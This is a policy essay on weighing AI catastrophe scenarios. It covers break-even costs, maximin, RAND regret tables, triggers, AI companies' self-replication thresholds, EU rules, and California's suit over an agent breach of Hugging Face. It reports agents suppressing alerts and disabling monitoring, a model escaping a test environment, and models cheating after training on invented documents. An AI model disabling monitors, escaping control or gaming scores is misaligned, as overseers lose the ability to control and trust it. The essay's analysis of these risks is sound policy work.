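Suppose a hypothetical outbreak would cost $100 billion. A $50 million programme to fix flaws in hospital computers would prevent 10 per cent of the loss, or $10 billion, so it pays if the chance of the outbreak is above 0.5 per cent. A restriction on AI that costs $50 billion and prevents 80 per cent of the loss, or $80 billion, pays only if the chance is above 62.5 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 2 per cent and another who puts it at 30 per cent should both fund the programme and reject the restriction.

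The share of the loss a measure prevents matters as much as the probability, though scenario writers seldom discuss it. If the hospital programme prevented 1 per cent of the loss instead of 10, its threshold would rise to 5 per cent. A ban on new open-weight models could prevent only a small share, because nobody can recall the weights people have already downloaded.

If a measure has benefits outside the scenario, the scenario can be less probable and the measure still worth its cost. If the hospital programme also saved $45 million by stopping ordinary criminals, its net cost would be $5 million, and it would be worth funding if the scenario's probability were above 0.05 per cent. Cheaper alternatives raise this threshold for expensive measures. With the hospital programme in place, only $90 billion of the loss remains, and a restriction that prevents 80 per cent of that is worth its cost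 only if the probability is above 69 per cent.

### When the loss is extinction

The rule is not useful when L is human extinction. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the threshold is zero, and the rule justifies any measure with the slightest chance of helping, whatever its drawbacks. It would then justify both banning open-weight models, which might prevent extinction by keeping them from criminals, and subsidising them, which might prevent it by giving defenders better tools.

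Giving extinction a finite value doesn't help much. American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and the $50 billion restriction would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above about one in 1.3 million. Nobody can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred million, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. And if the restriction itself had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction, perhaps by moving AI development to a more reckless country, that could cancel the whole benefit.

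Supporters of the precautionary principle try to avoid such calculations. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest because it still requires measures to be cost-effective. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, so an AI company would have to show that its model could not cause a catastrophe.

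The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions, because they carry risks too. The economist John Harsanyi made a related objection to maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Someone following this rule would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash.

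The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is usually unreasonable, but defends it when four conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The decision-makers care little about what they would gain by taking the risk.
- The other options could end in a way they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A ban on open-weight models to prevent extinction by self-replicating AI meets the first condition and arguably the third. It fails the second, because many people, including researchers, small companies and defenders who use those models, care a great deal about what they would lose. It also has trouble with the fourth, because a permanent loss of control is implausible with current systems. Gardiner's argument better supports precautions that take away little of value, such as monitoring agents during training. If better systems made the catastrophe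 realistic, the case for a ban would be stronger, but its supporters would still have to address the second condition.

### The reasonable worst case

The British government plans for emergencies using reasonable worst-case scenarios, and scores the impact and likelihood of each separately. In the National Risk Register, the lowest likelihood score means a chance below 0.2 per cent over the assessment period, and the highest means a chance above 25 per cent. So ministers can prepare for a severe event without believing it will happen.

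The public sometimes confuses how severe a scenario is with how likely it is. In July 2009 the government's reasonable worst case for swine flu included 65,000 deaths in Britain. Newspapers reported the figure as if it were a prediction, but fewer than 500 people died.

The method can also narrow a plan too much. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in 2024 that planners had relied on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with its effects instead of preventing the disease from spreading. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. Planning for self-replicating AI could go wrong in the same way. Officials can use a worst case in which hospitals lose their computers for two weeks to work out how many paper forms to print, but not how to remove the copies of the AI.

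### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed, starts with a plan instead of a prediction. Analysts use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. RAND researchers did this for a water agency in southern California and found that its plan failed mainly when a drier climate coincided with both less rain soaking into the groundwater and cuts to imported water. The agency could watch for that combination without knowing how likely it was.

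Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out in a given future than the best plan for that future. The table uses the hospital programme and the restriction from the break-even example, and adds a smaller outbreak that would cost $5 billion.

| Option | Regret if there is no outbreak | Regret in a $5 billion outbreak | Regret in a $100 billion outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
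| Do nothing | None | $0.45 billion | $30 billion |
| Hospital programme | $0.05 billion | None | $20.05 billion |
| Restriction | $50 billion | $46.45 billion | None |

An official who wants to minimise the maximum regret should choose the hospital programme. But this result depends on how bad the worst future is. If the analysts added an outbreak costing more than about $143 billion, the restriction would have the smallest maximum regret, however improbable that outbreak was. Anyone who can add a future to the table can therefore change the recommendation, so every future needs to pass the plausibility tests first. Lempert and colleagues recommend probability thresholds, which avoid part of this problem and bring back the break-even rule at the end of the analysis.

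### Triggers

Officials can also put off an expensive decision until they know more, provided they agree in advance on what would trigger a response and somebody has the authority to order it.

The trigger also has to come early enough. If copies double every five days and a clean-up takes 30 days to organise, officials who wait for 1,000 copies will face 64,000 by the time the clean-up starts. A better trigger would be an independent test in which an open-weight model copies itself onto monitored company servers, because this could come months before an outbreak.

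*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a 2026 post by OpenAI, describes a system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams if an agent in training seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when in doubt is sensible if stopping for an hour does much less harm than an escape would. But the system is useless if the agent can turn it off. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in the autumn that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

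### How replication stopped being a trigger

AI companies built their safety policies around triggers, and self-replication was one of the earliest.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and the theft of model weights. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them.

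According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the dangers. It later concluded that replication at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3. By 2025, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The policy treats this ability as a possible precursor to a model that earns money and uses it to run copies of itself on a large scale.

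Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and Air and colleagues report that the new version drops replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic's post about the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't mention replication, but it explains why the company had lost confidence in thresholds in general. Models had come close to some thresholds, and Anthropic's tests could not show whether they had crossed them. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an uncertain result made a weak case for action. It also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards the highest levels required.

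*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post about the 2024 version, complains that the policy mentioned replication only in passing and otherwise did not address models that copy their own weights out of the company or scheme against their developers. It points out that the earlier policy covered "containment", which includes a model escaping, while the new one covered only security against theft. A commenter on the post questions Anthropic's test of autonomy, which used five tasks and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, although it considers the resulting risk low. Weak tests can make a policy's triggers much less likely to go off, even if the triggers remain in the written policy.

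#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories, which can hold up a model's release, and research categories, which the company studies without setting a threshold. To be tracked, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria. In April 2025, OpenAI moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the research list because its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

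Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disagreed, pointing out that RepliBench, published the same week, showed models getting close to replication. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the research categories seemed good but raised the concern that models might undermine safeguards unnoticed.

The experiments since then allow a rough check against OpenAI's criteria.

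| OpenAI's criterion | Self-replication as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| There is a plausible route to severe harm | Plausible as far as disrupted hospitals, but not shown for harm on the scale OpenAI requires |
| Tests can measure the ability | Yes, since several groups have done so |
| The harm would be severe: thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No precedent |
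| People could not have caused it with the tools of 2021 | Probably met, because earlier worms could not devise new attacks |
| The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy | Doubtful, because people could remove copies gradually |

Zvi was right that researchers could already measure replication. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend on severity, where the evidence has hardly changed. Its definition of the category also excludes harm that depends on abilities it tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. An agent that breaks into one server after another, as Palisade's did, would come under the cybersecurity category, which still has thresholds. Those thresholds leave a larger gap for agents that spread by renting servers with money from fraud.

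Neither company's decision affects the risk of a deliberate release as much as the critics suggest. A threshold in Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, but the models that have fully copied themselves are open-weight models from other companies, including Alibaba and Meta. The decisions matter more if an agent starts copying itself inside the company that built it, which the July incident made look more realistic. Both policies also let the company relax its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without comparable ones, so a threshold may trigger weaker safeguards just as competition increases the danger.

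### A trigger that went off

On 7 August 2026 one of OpenAI's triggers went off, though for hacking rather than self-replication. The company decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of its two reasons. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)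 announced the model's release with stronger protections.

The trigger made OpenAI change course on preliminary evidence, at considerable cost, before anyone could prove that the model was dangerous. That is a success for the method. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were adequate. The trigger also came too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do.

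### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions models making copies of themselves among the risks of powerful general-purpose AI. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign the code must consider four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk they identify, they must write a suitable number of scenarios in suitable detail, use them to model the risk, and estimate, in words or numbers, how likely and how severe the harm would be. The scenarios are the start of the analysis, and the company must still show whether the risk is acceptable.

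OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, a far lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. An outbreak as costly as NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion of damage, would meet the legal threshold but fall well short of the company's own.

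This document brings replication back into OpenAI's rules, though not by name. The highest of its three levels for loss of control includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to step 5 of the self-replication scenario. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, so they are a weaker commitment than its thresholds for hacking.

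### What California says OpenAI should have foreseen

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Much of the case depends on what the company could have foreseen. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. Associated Press reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. No court has ruled on the claims.

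In law, a harm can be foreseeable without being probable. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that general kind of harm, not whether anyone predicted the exact sequence. It may be enough that someone could have foreseen that agents trained to hack, with their safeguards off, might break out of a poorly secured test environment, even if nobody foresaw that they would turn a software download service into a message board. A threat model is therefore better evidence of foreseeability than a scenario full of dates and characters.

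American courts use a version of the break-even rule for negligence. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. California's case doesn't rest on negligence, so the court may never apply this formula, but comparing the burden with the expected harm is still useful. OpenAI adopted monitoring within weeks of the attack, even though it adds 20 per cent to computing costs.

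CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The reply helps OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes the problem sound foreseeable.

The state also points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If companies learn that their published warnings will appear in lawsuits, some may publish fewer. Laws that require companies to publish their safety frameworks limit this effect, and silence would not help a company much if outside researchers had already described the danger.

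### What publishing a scenario does

The best argument for publishing scenarios is that they lead people to look for evidence. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for self-replication in 2023 because people had imagined it, and the same scenario partly influenced most of the later experiments. Scenarios also reach people who would never read a technical report. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

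Readers may not use a published scenario as its authors intended, and some will anchor on it, as Montgomery and Nelson warn. An author can reduce this risk by putting the threat model and numbers first and stating which of the five uses the scenario can support.

Scenarios are also useful in political arguments, often on both sides. A story about a race between American and Chinese AI companies can support an argument for a treaty or for going faster. A story about open-weight models copying themselves helps companies that sell access to closed ones, including Anthropic. That commercial interest is a good reason to want other groups to repeat Anthropic's experiments, though it doesn't make the experiments wrong.

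Talk of rogue AI can also shift the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta rejecting "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blaming a culture that put growth before safety. Both accounts can be true, because the agents did things nobody had told them to do and managers had decided how closely to watch them.

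Another worry is that AI models learn from what people write about AI. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that Claude cheats to get high scores. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but the model cheated more afterwards. Standard further training removed the worst of this behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights from scratch and varied how much of the training text described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding text about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, and adding text about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effects but did not remove them.

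These experiments show that such texts can influence a model, but the researchers deliberately added large numbers of them. One more scenario would be a tiny part of the trillions of words in a leading model's training data, which already include decades of novels about murderous computers. Neither study tested whether stories about self-replication make agents copy themselves. The evidence is much too weak to justify keeping scenarios secret, which would also keep them from the people who might act on them, but it does justify a precaution that takes very little effort. Authors can add a standard marker, a unique string of characters that lets AI companies find the document and leave it out of training, though this works only if the companies look for it.
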